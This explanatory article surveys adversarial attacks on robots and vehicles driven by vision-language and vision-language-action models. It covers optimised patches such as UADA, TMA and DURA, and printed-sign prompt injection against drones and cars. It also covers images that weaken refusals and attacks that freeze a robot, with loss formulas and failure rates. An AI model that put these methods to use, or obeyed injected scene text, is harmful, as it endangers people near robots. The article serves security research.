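# Adversarial patches and conflicting visual and verbal inputs as attacks on robots and vehicles that use vision-language models

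## How robots use vision-language models and how images can mislead them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a physical body, such as a robot arm, a drone or a vehicle. Much recent work in the field builds on two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Developers like both because they generalise. Nobody can write a rule for every odd road junction or cluttered worktop, but a model trained on a large amount of internet data may cope with one that was not in that data. These models also create a new vulnerability, because whatever is in front of the camera becomes input to the model. An attacker can use a printed pattern, a sign or a misleading arrangement of objects to change what the robot does, without touching it or breaking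 into its software.

### Two routes from a camera frame to a movement

*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source VLA of the same name, describes three parts that most recent VLMs share. A vision encoder divides the image into small tiles and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A projector, a small network, converts the embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted embeddings together with the prompt and predicts one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Researchers also call the tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.

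The projector's step is the important one for security because it turns image data into the same kind of vectors as words, and one language model then processes both. The owner's instruction and a word painted on a wall enter by different routes, but none of the three parts is specifically designed to treat only the owner's instruction as an order. If the model distinguishes between them at all, it does so because of its training.

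In one common design, the VLM writes a command in words and conventional control software carries it out. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks with printed signs, describes one such drone. When the drone has to land in an emergency, it photographs the buildings below, and the VLM receives the picture with a question about which rooftop is safest. The model names a roof, and a controller flies the drone there. The study also describes a small robot car whose VLM processes each camera frame and issues a command such as "continue" or "stop".

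*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a driving system of the same name, in which a VLM reaches a decision by answering a series of questions. The VLM first identifies the important objects in the scene, then predicts what they will do, then lists safe actions for the car. The system passes earlier answers along as context for later questions. In the behaviour stage that follows, the model states in plain language what the car should do, using five categories of speed and five of steering. In the last step of the original system, a VLM with a second set of fine-tuned weights turns the image and the behaviour sentence into a path of waypoints. Burbano and colleagues attack a version of DriveLM that stops one stage earlier and outputs the high-level action.

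The behaviour sentence seems to have a real effect on the predicted path. On recorded drives, the path's average error was 1.39 when the model wrote the sentence first, against 2.63 for the same kind of network trained to predict the path directly from the image. The second network also lacked the question-and-answer training, which may explain part of the difference. An attacker who can change the behaviour sentence can therefore probably change the path too, even if the model answered every earlier question about pedestrians and traffic lights correctly.

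A VLA does away with the sentence. OpenVLA is the best-documented case, and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) traces the route of a frame through it:

1. The model receives one image from a camera that looks at the robot from outside, at 224 × 224 pixels, and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot".
2. Two vision encoders each produce 256 embeddings. One of them, SigLIP, contributes more about what things are, and the other, DINOv2, more about where they are.
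3. The projector converts the joined embeddings, and Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, processes them along with the instruction.
4. Llama 2 produces seven tokens, which the software translates back into seven numbers, and the arm moves.

Three of the numbers give the change in the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, three give the change in its rotation, and the last controls whether it opens or closes. Language models output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA's developers had to convert continuous movements into a finite set. For each of the seven dimensions, they divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data into 256 equal bins. They then overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary with one token per bin. At each step, the model outputs seven tokens, one for each dimension.

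Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 in the movement they represent. An attack that makes the model choose a wrong bin may therefore shift it only to the next one, a change too small to matter. To make the robot fail its task, the attacker has to shift the choice many bins away, or shift it slightly in the same direction many times.

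The second option is realistic because OpenVLA has no memory. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes the model's input as a single image and the instruction, with no earlier frames. The model runs at about six steps per second on a consumer graphics card, and a pattern affects every step during which it is in view. The effect stops when the pattern leaves the frame, but by then the arm may be in a position from which it cannot recover.

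Flow-based policies output continuous action values rather than choosing among bins. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that adds a separate "action expert" of 300 million parameters to a 3-billion-parameter VLM. The model takes as input two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles. The expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten small steps. At each step the network computes a direction v from the current numbers A and the observation o, and the software updates A to A + 0.1 · v(A, o). The result is a block of 50 consecutive actions, which covers one second of movement at π0's top control rate of 50 actions per second. Attacks that work by shifting probability from one bin to another don't apply to such policies, so an attacker would need a different objective.

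Both output formats are in current use. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes recent manipulation policies as mostly a VLM with an action head attached, which is either continuous, like π0's, or discrete, like OpenVLA's. Most of these VLMs have between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Attack studies still rely heavily on OpenVLA, in good part because it is convenient to use. It was the first fully open-source VLA of its size, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that many later systems use it as their base. However, the later OpenVLA-OFT variant replaces the action tokens with continuous values, so results from attacks on the 2024 model are weaker evidence about its successors than about the model itself.

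### Adversarial examples and adversarial patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. In the usual textbook case, described in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that people can't tell apart from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a particular wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, the network labeled all the altered images "ostrich".

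An image classifier can withstand heavy random noise better than much smaller changes computed to mislead it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the classifier still identified about half correctly. Computed changes that were much smaller reduced its accuracy to zero.

The vision encoder in a robot's VLM usually comes from a model trained earlier on images. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) argue in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, that the encoder keeps that model's weaknesses. Adversarial examples made for ordinary image classifiers can fool the encoder, and the robot's later processing steps then rely on a false description of the scene.

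An attacker in the street cannot change every pixel by an invisible amount, because that requires control of the digital image. The attacker can instead use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that covers part of the image and is optimised to make a model err. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) describes an early example, the work of Brown and colleagues (2017), as a method to print stickers that fool a classifier. Because the patch does not have to be invisible, the attacker can change the pixels inside it as much as the printer allows.

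If I is the camera image, a the attacker's pattern and m a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the model receives (1 − m) · I + m · a. To find a good pattern, the attacker pastes a first attempt into many images, runs the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the pattern and repeats. Wang and colleagues also rotate and skew the picture at random so that the patch does not depend on one exact camera angle. Their objectives are defined directly on the seven movement numbers.

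### What the attacker knows and wants

The difficulty of the adjustment step depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. Someone who downloads OpenVLA and optimises a poster against it has white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. For example, an attacker might be able to send pictures to the model behind a delivery drone and read the replies. Grey-box access means the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

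"Black-box" attackers vary widely in what they know and can access. The attacker in *CHAI* cannot see the target model's weights or gradients, but can query the model offline and knows the robot's task and the developers' standing instructions to the model, which is much more than a passer-by knows. An attacker who cannot query the target must build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Black-box assumptions are common in the wider literature on models that combine several kinds of input. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box, and 9 a mixture.

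Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, so it maximises the model's loss, or measured error, against the correct answer. It succeeds if the arm drops the cup anywhere other than on the shelf. A targeted attack minimises the loss against one chosen answer, such as the name of the roof where the attacker wants the drone to land. Targeted attacks are usually harder because only one wrong answer counts as success. Jain and colleagues list a third objective, which is to make the model more likely to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

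Transfer means that an attack built on one model or in one scene also works on another. A patch optimised against one warehouse robot transfers between models if it also disturbs a robot running a different model. A sign designed from photographs of a rooftop at noon transfers between scenes if it still works at dusk. Papers use the same word for both, although they are separate achievements. A universal patch is a single patch meant to work across many images, tasks or viewpoints. This is close to a minimum requirement in robotics because the camera or the scene keeps moving.

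That movement also makes the type of test important. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the camera sees next. As a drone descends towards a marked roof, for example, the marking grows, tilts and shifts in the frame, and the model has to decide again. An open-loop test scores the model on recorded images, so its errors don't affect the images that follow. Sima and colleagues tested DriveLM in an open loop and list this as a limitation. Open-loop tests could understate or overstate the effect of an attack. In a closed loop, small errors can accumulate until the robot fails its task, but the robot may also drift to where the patch is out of view and carry on as normal.

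### LIBERO and the ways of counting failure

Most of the closed-loop results for VLAs come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and must carry over what it knows. It contains 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators. Researchers who test attacks mainly use four sets of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

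The simulator checks logical conditions, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and ends the run as a success once all of them hold. Because these conditions concern the objects and not the arm's route, a run in which the arm swings wildly across the table before putting the bowl in the right place can still pass. LIBERO may therefore understate the danger to a person standing nearby. Wang and colleagues also count a run as failed if it takes longer than the longest demonstration in the training data for that set, so an attack can cause a run to fail just by slowing the robot down.

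Wang and colleagues measure the failure rate, the share of trials in which the robot does not complete its task, over 500 trials per set. The clean rate is the failure rate without an attack, and on LIBERO it is far from zero. Wang and colleagues also tested a patch of random noise, which covers part of the image but is not optimised.

| Task set | What differs between its tasks | Clean failure rate | Failure rate with a random-noise patch |
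|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move, told apart by position | 15.3% | 28.8% |
| Object | Which object to pick up and place | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same layout | 20.8% | 21.0% |
| Long | Objects, layouts and skills together, over longer sequences | 46.3% | 48.4% |

OpenVLA fails nearly half of the Long tasks without an attack, so an attack that raises the failure rate to 100% adds 53.7 percentage points. On Object, reaching 100% adds 88.4 points. A patch of random noise almost doubles the failure rate on Spatial, although results there varied widely from task to task. Comparing an optimised patch only with an unpatched scene will therefore credit the optimisation with some failures that any unfamiliar object might have caused.

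Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Burbano and colleagues measure it as the share of images on which the VLM gives exactly the answer the attacker wanted. A model sometimes gives that answer without an attack, so the success rate should be compared with the clean rate, which is how often the model gives the same answer with no attack sign in view. Without a sign, GPT-4o never chose the attacker's roof in their landing images, but InternVL, an open-weights model, gave the attacker's answer on about 33% of one set of driving images.

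The failure rate and the attack success rate can differ widely. If an attacker wants a robot arm to push a cup off the table and the arm freezes every time instead, the failure rate is 100% and the attack success rate is zero. Researchers do not always distinguish between them. The targeted attack by Wang and colleagues aims to hold chosen movement numbers at zero, but their main results are failure rates, which also count runs that went wrong in some other way. They describe their 43% result on a physical arm as a rise in the failure rate in one place and as an attack success rate in another.

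Wang and colleagues propose the normalised action discrepancy to measure how far an attack makes the robot deviate from the correct movement, which neither of the other measures captures. It divides the distance between the attacked movement and the correct one by the largest distance the robot's limits would have allowed, then averages the result over the movement numbers under attack. A value of 0% means no deviation, and 100% means the largest possible deviation. The measure describes single actions, so by itself it gives little indication of whether the task failed.

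### What the attacker puts in front of the camera

Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's objective. For robots, it is also practical to sort them by what appears in the scene, which a bystander could notice and a defender could look for. Sorted this way, the attacks fall into four families.

The first is an optimised pattern, the adversarial patch. It need not mean anything to a human viewer, because it works by changing the numbers that the vision encoder passes on. VLAs are a natural target because an attacker who has the weights can differentiate the whole computation from pixels to movement. Burbano and colleagues argue that limits on size, perspective and context make patches less practical against robots that decide in words.

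The second family of attacks uses readable words. In environmental prompt injection, a model treats words in the physical scene as an instruction. The attack exploits an ability that developers want the model to have, since a car that ignored all writing would also ignore a road worker's sign. *CHAI*, the sign attack on drones and cars, belongs to this family.

In the third family of attacks, the scene contradicts the instruction, though it may contain no odd pattern or writing. The attacker exploits grounding, the link a model makes between a word and the thing in the image it refers to. This link can be easy to break. In LIBERO's Spatial set, the instruction identifies one of two identical bowls by its position, so someone who rearranges the table can make the description fit the other bowl, or neither. The model may then resolve the conflict between image and text wrongly, a failure called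 multimodal confusion. Jain and colleagues trace such errors to the stage that combines the two inputs, where a model can give one of them too much weight or fail to reconcile them.

The fourth family consists of images that weaken refusals. Developers train many VLMs to refuse harmful requests, but Burbano and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which a single optimised image made such models comply with a wide range of them. The technique resembles that of the first family, whose patches make a robot fail at a harmless task, but these images could instead lead a robot to competently carry out a request it should have refused.

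## Patches that change a robot's movements

A patch only has to change one label to fool an image classifier, but to disrupt a robot arm it has to change a stream of movements, several times a second, while the arm and the objects around it shift in the frame. Wang and colleagues built such patches for OpenVLA and presented them at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2025. Several later teams use their attacks as a baseline.

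### How an attacker optimises a patch

The attacker needs white-box access to a model and a set of recorded robot runs, in which every camera frame comes with an instruction and the correct movement. The patch starts out as random coloured pixels. A program then repeats the following steps, typically thousands of times:

1. Paste the current patch into a batch of frames.
2. Rotate and skew the patched frames by random amounts.
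3. Run the model on them and read off the predicted movements.
4. Compute the loss, a number that falls as the movements get closer to what the attacker wants.
5. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel of the patch, and change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. Wang and colleagues run steps 2 to 5 many times within each round to get steadier gradients. More repetitions made the robot's movements deviate further, but beyond a certain point they mainly added time. An outsider may have trouble getting the recordings, and *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) considers attackers who have only limited observations of the robot.

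Step 2 is there because ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working when the camera moves. If the attacker optimises against one exact image, the pattern depends on every pixel staying where it was, and a slight turn or a change in the light can undo it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the variation into the optimisation. They called the method Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of maximising the probability of a wrong label y for one image x, they maximise its average over many transformed copies:

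maximise over x: E_t [ log P(y | t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a shift or a change of brightness, and E_t is the average over all of them. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for visible changes, but a patch attacker can drop that penalty.

In practice, the program draws a few new transformations at each update and averages their gradients. Suppose making one pixel redder helps the attack when the camera is on the left but hurts it when the camera is on the right. The two effects roughly cancel, so the pixel barely changes. Changes that help from almost every angle add up over many updates and make up most of the finished pattern.

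Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs to make an image classifier give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. On average, the classifier gave that label under 96.4% of random transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised for the label "rifle". In 100 photographs taken from a wide range of angles, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times and "turtle" only twice. It labelled a baseball optimised for "espresso" as "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

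The attacker has to change the object more to cover a wider range of transformations. A patch can be changed a lot, which is one reason the method suits patches. However, the method prepares a patch only for the variations that the attacker simulates. Wang and colleagues simulated rotation and skew but not, for example, glare.

Wang and colleagues' LIBERO tests also don't measure how well the variation worked, because each patch stayed unrotated at a fixed place in the frame. The simulated failure rates below are therefore for a patch that never moves in the image. The patch covered neither the robot nor the objects, which rules out failures caused simply by hiding them. The evidence that such patterns can still work when the camera moves comes mainly from tests on classifiers, such as the turtle experiment.

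### Three objectives for a robot arm

The loss in step 4 determines what kind of patch the optimisation produces. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues use the standard loss for misleading a classifier, which lowers the probability of the correct bin. This loss treats all wrong bins alike, so a shift to the neighbouring bin, which hardly changes the arm's movement, counts as much as a shift to the far end of the range. They also designed three objectives that take the geometry of movement into account.

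**Push each movement towards its farthest limit.** The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) first finds which end of the movement's range lies farther from the correct value. If the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the farther end is −1. The program then computes the model's average output, s, by multiplying each bin's value v_b by the probability p_b that the model gives it, and adding up the results. With f as the farther end, the loss for each attacked movement i is a squared distance:

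s_i = Σ_b p_b · v_b

L_UADA = Σ_i (s_i − f_i)²

Using the average lets the optimisation make progress before the model's top choice changes. If the model puts half its probability on 0.2 and half on −0.4, the average s is −0.1. Moving any probability towards −1 lowers the loss, and moving it to a farther bin lowers the loss more.

**Turn the direction of travel.** The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) uses only the three numbers that move the gripper along x, y and z. Together they form an arrow in space. If y is the correct arrow and y′ the arrow under attack, the loss is

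L_UPA = α · cos(y′, y) + β / ‖y′ − y‖

where α and β set the balance between the two terms. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so lowering it turns the gripper away from its path. The other term falls as the distance between the arrows grows. For a correct movement of 0.2 along x, an output of 0.1 has a cosine of 1 even though it is only half as long. An output of −0.2 has a cosine of −1. The idea is that small errors in a consistent direction will add up over a run.

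**Force a chosen value.** The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) picks a target bin for one or more movements and raises its probability:

L_TMA = − Σ_i log P(target bin for movement i)

This is the usual loss for training a classifier, with the attacker's value in place of the correct one. That value is the same in every frame, so an attacker can hold the arm still along one axis or push it steadily one way, but picking up a knife and moving it towards someone would need different values at different moments.

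*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that UADA depends on how OpenVLA maps tokens to movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that most existing patches work poorly on models other than the one they were developed on.

### Measuring how far a movement is off

The formula for the normalised action discrepancy (NAD) over I attacked movements, with a as the model's output, y the correct value, and y_min and y_max the ends of the range, is

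NAD = (1/I) · Σ_i |a_i − y_i| / max(|y_i − y_min|, |y_i − y_max|)

If the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, as in the earlier example, the largest possible error is 1.2, at an output of −1. The range has 256 bins, each about 0.0078 wide, so an error of one bin scores 0.0078 / 1.2, or about 0.65%. An output of −0.4 has an error of 0.6 and scores 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. Both would count equally as errors in a measure of classification accuracy.

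When Wang and colleagues attacked the x movement alone, UADA reached a NAD of 21.0% and the borrowed classifier loss reached 14.1%. For a correct value of 0.2, a score of 21% means an error of about 0.25, or 32 bins. UADA is designed to reach 100%, so even the strongest of these patches pushed the arm only part of the way to its limits.

### Untargeted results in simulation

Wang and colleagues optimised one set of patches against the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long tasks, using simulated frames. They optimised a second set against the original OpenVLA, using BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots. They call these the "simulation" and "physical" settings, but they tested both sets in the LIBERO simulator. Each patch covered 5% of the image. The table gives failure rates for attacks on the three position movements, averaged over the four task sets.

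| What is in view | Failure rate, patch from simulated frames | NAD | Failure rate, patch from real recordings | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | – | 23.5% | – |
| Random-noise patch | 28.3% | – | 28.3% | – |
| Borrowed classifier loss | 99.5% | 11.4% | 78.8% | 23.8% |
| UADA | 100% | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 14.5% | 70.7% | 26.9% |

The random-noise patch raises the failure rate by about 5 points on average, compared with 76.5 for UADA, so most of the effect comes from the optimisation. OpenVLA also seems easy to disrupt. With simulated frames, the loss borrowed from classifiers causes failure in 99.5% of runs, so the robot-specific objectives can add almost nothing on that measure. With real recordings, where the attacker's data looks less like the scene under attack, UADA still causes failure in every run, compared with 78.8% of runs for the borrowed loss.

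Despite its careful geometry, UPA causes fewer failures than the borrowed loss in both settings. Wang and colleagues report 89.7% for UPA in their main results but 93.4% for the same version in a separate comparison of weightings, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

NAD is a poor predictor of failure across the two settings. Patches from real recordings have higher scores but cause fewer failures or the same number. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the greater variety of real-world data, which leaves more room for large errors. They computed NAD on different data in each setting, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing objectives within a column.

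In the recorded paths, the gripper swung far from its normal route under UADA and moved erratically under UPA, sometimes leaving the camera's view. Both could be dangerous to someone standing next to the arm, but the attacker did not choose where the arm went. A run in which the arm swings wildly and one in which it misses the bowl by a centimetre also count equally as failures.

### Targeted results in simulation

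In the main targeted test, Wang and colleagues used TMA to hold chosen movements at zero. With patches from simulated frames, holding movement along the x axis at zero made 99.5% of runs fail, and holding all three position movements at zero made every run fail. Holding rotation about the x axis at zero made only 67.6% fail. Many of the tasks, such as picking up a bowl, don't need that rotation, so the robot may still finish the job even when the attack suppresses it. With patches from real recordings, average failure rates for holding a single movement at zero ranged from 51.0% to 88.6%.

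These are all failure rates, so they don't show how often a patch held a movement at zero. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring control in a smaller test, where they chose targets of 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1 for the x movement and measured the average distance between the model's output and the target. With simulated frames, the average distance was between 0.05 and 0.13, which is close on a scale from −1 to 1. Patches from real recordings did about as well.

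The patches steered the output, but the failure rates in this test, between 74.2% and 87.8% with simulated frames, were lower than for a target of zero. The arm probably could not have completed the task if a patch had held the x movement at its limit for a whole run. About a quarter of the runs with a target of −1 succeeded, so the patch probably failed to control the movement for much of the time in those runs. Larger patches brought the output closer to the target and caused more failures.

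Even with perfect control of this kind, an attacker could only make the arm stop or drift in one direction while the patch is in view. That could harm a person who is in the way, but the attacker could not use the patch to give the robot a new task or command a harmful act.

### A real arm, and patches that look like one

Wang and colleagues also tried UADA on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a fixed webcam giving an over-the-shoulder view. They used only simple tasks that the model could already do without a patch, such as putting a carrot on a plate or turning a pot upright. Over 100 trials, the average failure rate was 43%.

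The 43% failure rate on the real arm is substantial, but it is less than half the rate in the simulator. Printing, lighting and perspective probably all weakened the pattern, although the experiment does not separate their effects. Since Wang and colleagues excluded tasks that the model failed without the patch, nearly all of the 43% is an increase in failures. But they report no random-noise patch for the real arm, so some of those failures might have happened with any bright, unfamiliar object on the table. The main text mentions three tasks but the supplement lists four, so it is unclear which runs the average covers.

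Some of the finished patches closely resemble the joints of a robot arm, although the objectives don't reward this resemblance. Wang and colleagues suspect that VLAs learn from too few robots and camera positions, and come to depend on how one particular arm looks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) offers some support. It compares the vision encoder's output with and without a UADA patch and finds strong robot-like features where the patch sits.

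This makes sense for OpenVLA, which receives no joint angles and has to infer the position of its arm from the picture. If the encoder represents a pattern as a second arm, the model could plan from the wrong starting position. Such an error would also explain why one patch can disrupt many tasks, since every task requires the model to locate the arm.

### Natural-looking patches that steer towards a chosen action

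The patches above are garish, and a person who sees one on a workbench may well remove it. Making them also requires access to the model's weights. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with an attack called DURA, whose patches resemble ordinary pictures.

DURA relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in small steps until a picture emerges. The generator works on a latent, a compressed list of numbers that stands for the picture. DURA begins with the latent of a harmless picture, adds some noise, and then removes it again while nudging the result towards the attack. Each step has three parts:

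1. Blend the current latent z with the latent z_clean that the harmless picture would have at this stage: z_mix = (1 − w) · z + w · z_clean.
2. Let the generator remove a little noise from z_mix.
3. Subtract s · g, where g is the direction in which the attack's loss rises and s is the step size.

The blending and the generator keep the patch looking like a picture, and the subtraction makes it work as an attack. As in TMA, the loss measures how far the model's output is from a fixed target action, averaged over many frames with the patch in different positions. Unlike UADA and UPA, DURA doesn't need the correct movement for each frame.

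With white-box access, the program computes g from the model's gradients. Without it, the program can estimate g by trial and error. It generates many slightly different versions of the patch, sends each to the model, and records how far the returned movements are from the target. It then shifts the patch towards the versions that came closer to the target than average and away from those that ended up farther from it. The attacker needs to see only the movements, but must be able to submit any image and instruction.

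The default budget is 204,800 queries per patch, which would take nine to ten hours at OpenVLA's rate of about six steps per second. A passer-by could not run that many queries on someone else's robot, but a customer who owns the same model might be able to run them on their own.

Han and colleagues report an "attack success rate" that counts every run in which the robot fails its task, so it is the robot's failure rate. They also test the harmless picture before it is optimised, which is a valuable control.

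| OpenVLA on LIBERO | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% |
| Harmless picture | 39.5% |
| TMA adapted to black-box access | 42.3% |
| DURA, black-box | 86.0% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% |

An ordinary picture in the frame raises the failure rate by 16 points, and on the Long tasks the rate reaches 67%. The black-box version of TMA has a failure rate of 42.3%, barely higher than with the harmless picture, so without this control it would have looked like a modest success. With DURA's black-box patches, the failure rate is 46.5 points higher than with the harmless picture. With patches built from real recordings, the black-box failure rate was 79.3%.

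Han and colleagues measure control separately, using attack precision, the share of steps in a run where the robot's action matches the target. It averaged 82.0% with white-box access and 67.3% with black-box access. Without a patch it was 25.0%, because the robot sometimes performs the target action anyway. Attack precision is much better evidence of steering than a failure rate, since a robot can fail every task and still depart from the attacker's chosen action in nearly a fifth of its steps. Han and colleagues conclude that the patch's optimisation, and not just its presence, causes the behaviour. Their attack precision results don't quite establish this, because they compare the optimised patch with no patch rather than with the harmless picture.

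DURA made π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, fail in every run, with or without access to its weights. TMA, with access to the weights, caused failure in only 58.0% of runs. The failure rate with the harmless picture was 20.8%.

Patches that covered 1% of the image or less had a modest effect on OpenVLA, but the failure rate on the Spatial tasks was 77% when the patch covered 2% and 99% when it covered 5%. On six automatic measures of image quality, a DURA patch changed the scene less than a UADA, UPA or TMA patch did. Han and colleagues did not ask people whether they would notice the patch, which is what matters in a workshop.

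On a real Franka arm, they printed a patch and placed it in view while the robot was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm went to the target action and stopped. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. In another demonstration, the patch made the arm move forward when it should not have. Switching the effect on and off within a single run is persuasive evidence that the patch caused it, but these demonstrations don't provide a success rate over repeated trials to compare with the 43% on the UR10e.

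### An attack on a flow-based policy

UADA and TMA need bins, which flow-based policies lack. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* that an attack can work without bins. They attack π0.5, a successor to π0 that is also flow-based.

The attack does not use a patch. It makes a tiny change to every pixel in the image, and computes a new one each time the robot plans its next movements. In the main experiments, the robot carried out five actions between one plan and the next. The objective has two main parts, which the attacker tries to make as large as possible:

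L_end = Σ_h ω_h · ‖a′_h − a_h‖

L_path = (1/K) · Σ_k ‖v′_k − v_k‖

Here a_h is the robot's h-th upcoming action, ω_h is its weight, and v_k is the direction the network computes at refinement step k of K. Primes mark the values under attack. L_end rewards a different final movement, while L_path rewards a different direction at every refinement step, so the attacker gets useful gradients from the whole calculation and not only from its result.

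Pan and colleagues tested whether L_path helps by running the attack with and without it. In the table below, the first column gives the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale of 255 levels, and the others give the drop in task success on the main LIBERO task.

| Largest change per colour value | With L_path | Without L_path |
|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 98 points | 98 points |
| 2 levels | 91 points | 87 points |
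| 1 level | 38 points | 17 points |

Random noise within the three-level limit caused no drop in success. At that limit, both attacks made nearly every run fail, and adding L_path only increased the deviation from the correct movements, by 36% on average. L_path becomes useful under a tighter limit, but the one-level result rests on eight random seeds with a few runs each and varied a lot between seeds. The statistical tests cover the size of the deviation but not the drop in success, so the evidence that L_path increases deviation is stronger than the evidence that it causes more failures.

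The main task also seems easy to attack. Pan and colleagues chose it partly because attacks on it had a clear effect. On two other Spatial tasks, the full two-level attack reduced success by 35 and 47 points, while the one-level version reduced it by 5 points or less.

The attack requires π0.5's weights, control of the digital camera feed, and enough computing power to optimise a new image for every plan, so an attacker in the street could not carry it out. The tests were all in simulation, but they show that continuous outputs do not in themselves protect a model, because an attacker with access to its gradients can define an objective on whatever it computes. Pan and colleagues did not test a printed patch against π0.5, which would have to achieve the same effect with one fixed pattern.

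### Images that make a robot stop responding

An attacker can stop a robot by holding every movement at zero. Some VLAs also have a token that means "do nothing" or "end of the action", which an attacker can try to make the model output. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with small changes to the whole image. Its team is different from the one behind UADA.

The attacker in their scenario has the model's weights but doesn't know what instruction the user will give. An image that freezes the robot when it hears "pick up the carrot" may do nothing when it hears "close the drawer". FreezeVLA therefore alternates between two searches. One takes a set of about 20 instructions and swaps words for synonyms, keeping a swap if it makes the model less likely to freeze. This yields instructions that resist the attack. The other search changes the image so that the model freezes in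 spite of them. In symbols, the attacker solves

min over x′, max over p: Σ_p L(x′, p)

where x′ is the altered image, p ranges over the reworded instructions, and L is low when the model is likely to output the freezing token. The rewording can produce nonsense. In one example, "put the bowl on the scale" ended up as "put the bowl on the see cable car". The instructions only have to be difficult for the attack, and nobody needs to be able to follow them.

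Wang, Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the altered image consistently freezes the model under the original instruction, so their measure is a true attack success rate. The following figures are averages over four LIBERO task sets, with each colour value changed by at most 4 levels.

| Method | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| One instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
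| Many instructions | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| FreezeVLA, best version | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

FreezeVLA's overall average attack success rate is 76.2%. On OpenVLA, nearly all of the gain comes from optimising against many instructions at once, and the search for difficult wordings adds little. The search matters more on π0, where adding it raised the success rate from 25.4% to 54.2% with the same randomly chosen starting instructions. The best version also starts from a more varied set of instructions, written by a language model.

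The 59.8% in the π0 column may not apply to flow-based policies, because Wang, Li and colleagues describe π0 as ending its actions with a token. This description fits the token-based π0-FAST better than the original, flow-based π0.

They also argue that freezing lasts longer than the effects of other attacks. An attack that makes the robot move wrongly also moves the arm or the camera, so the altered image may no longer fit what the camera sees. A frozen robot keeps its view, so the same image keeps working. This is plausible if nothing else in the scene changes, but a person walking past or a change in the light would alter the view even if the robot stayed still. The experiments, all in simulation, don't cover such changes. The measure also applies to individual images, so it doesn't show how long a robot would stay frozen in a closed loop. Han and colleagues nevertheless list the same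 95.4% for OpenVLA beside their own failure rates, as if the two were the same quantity.

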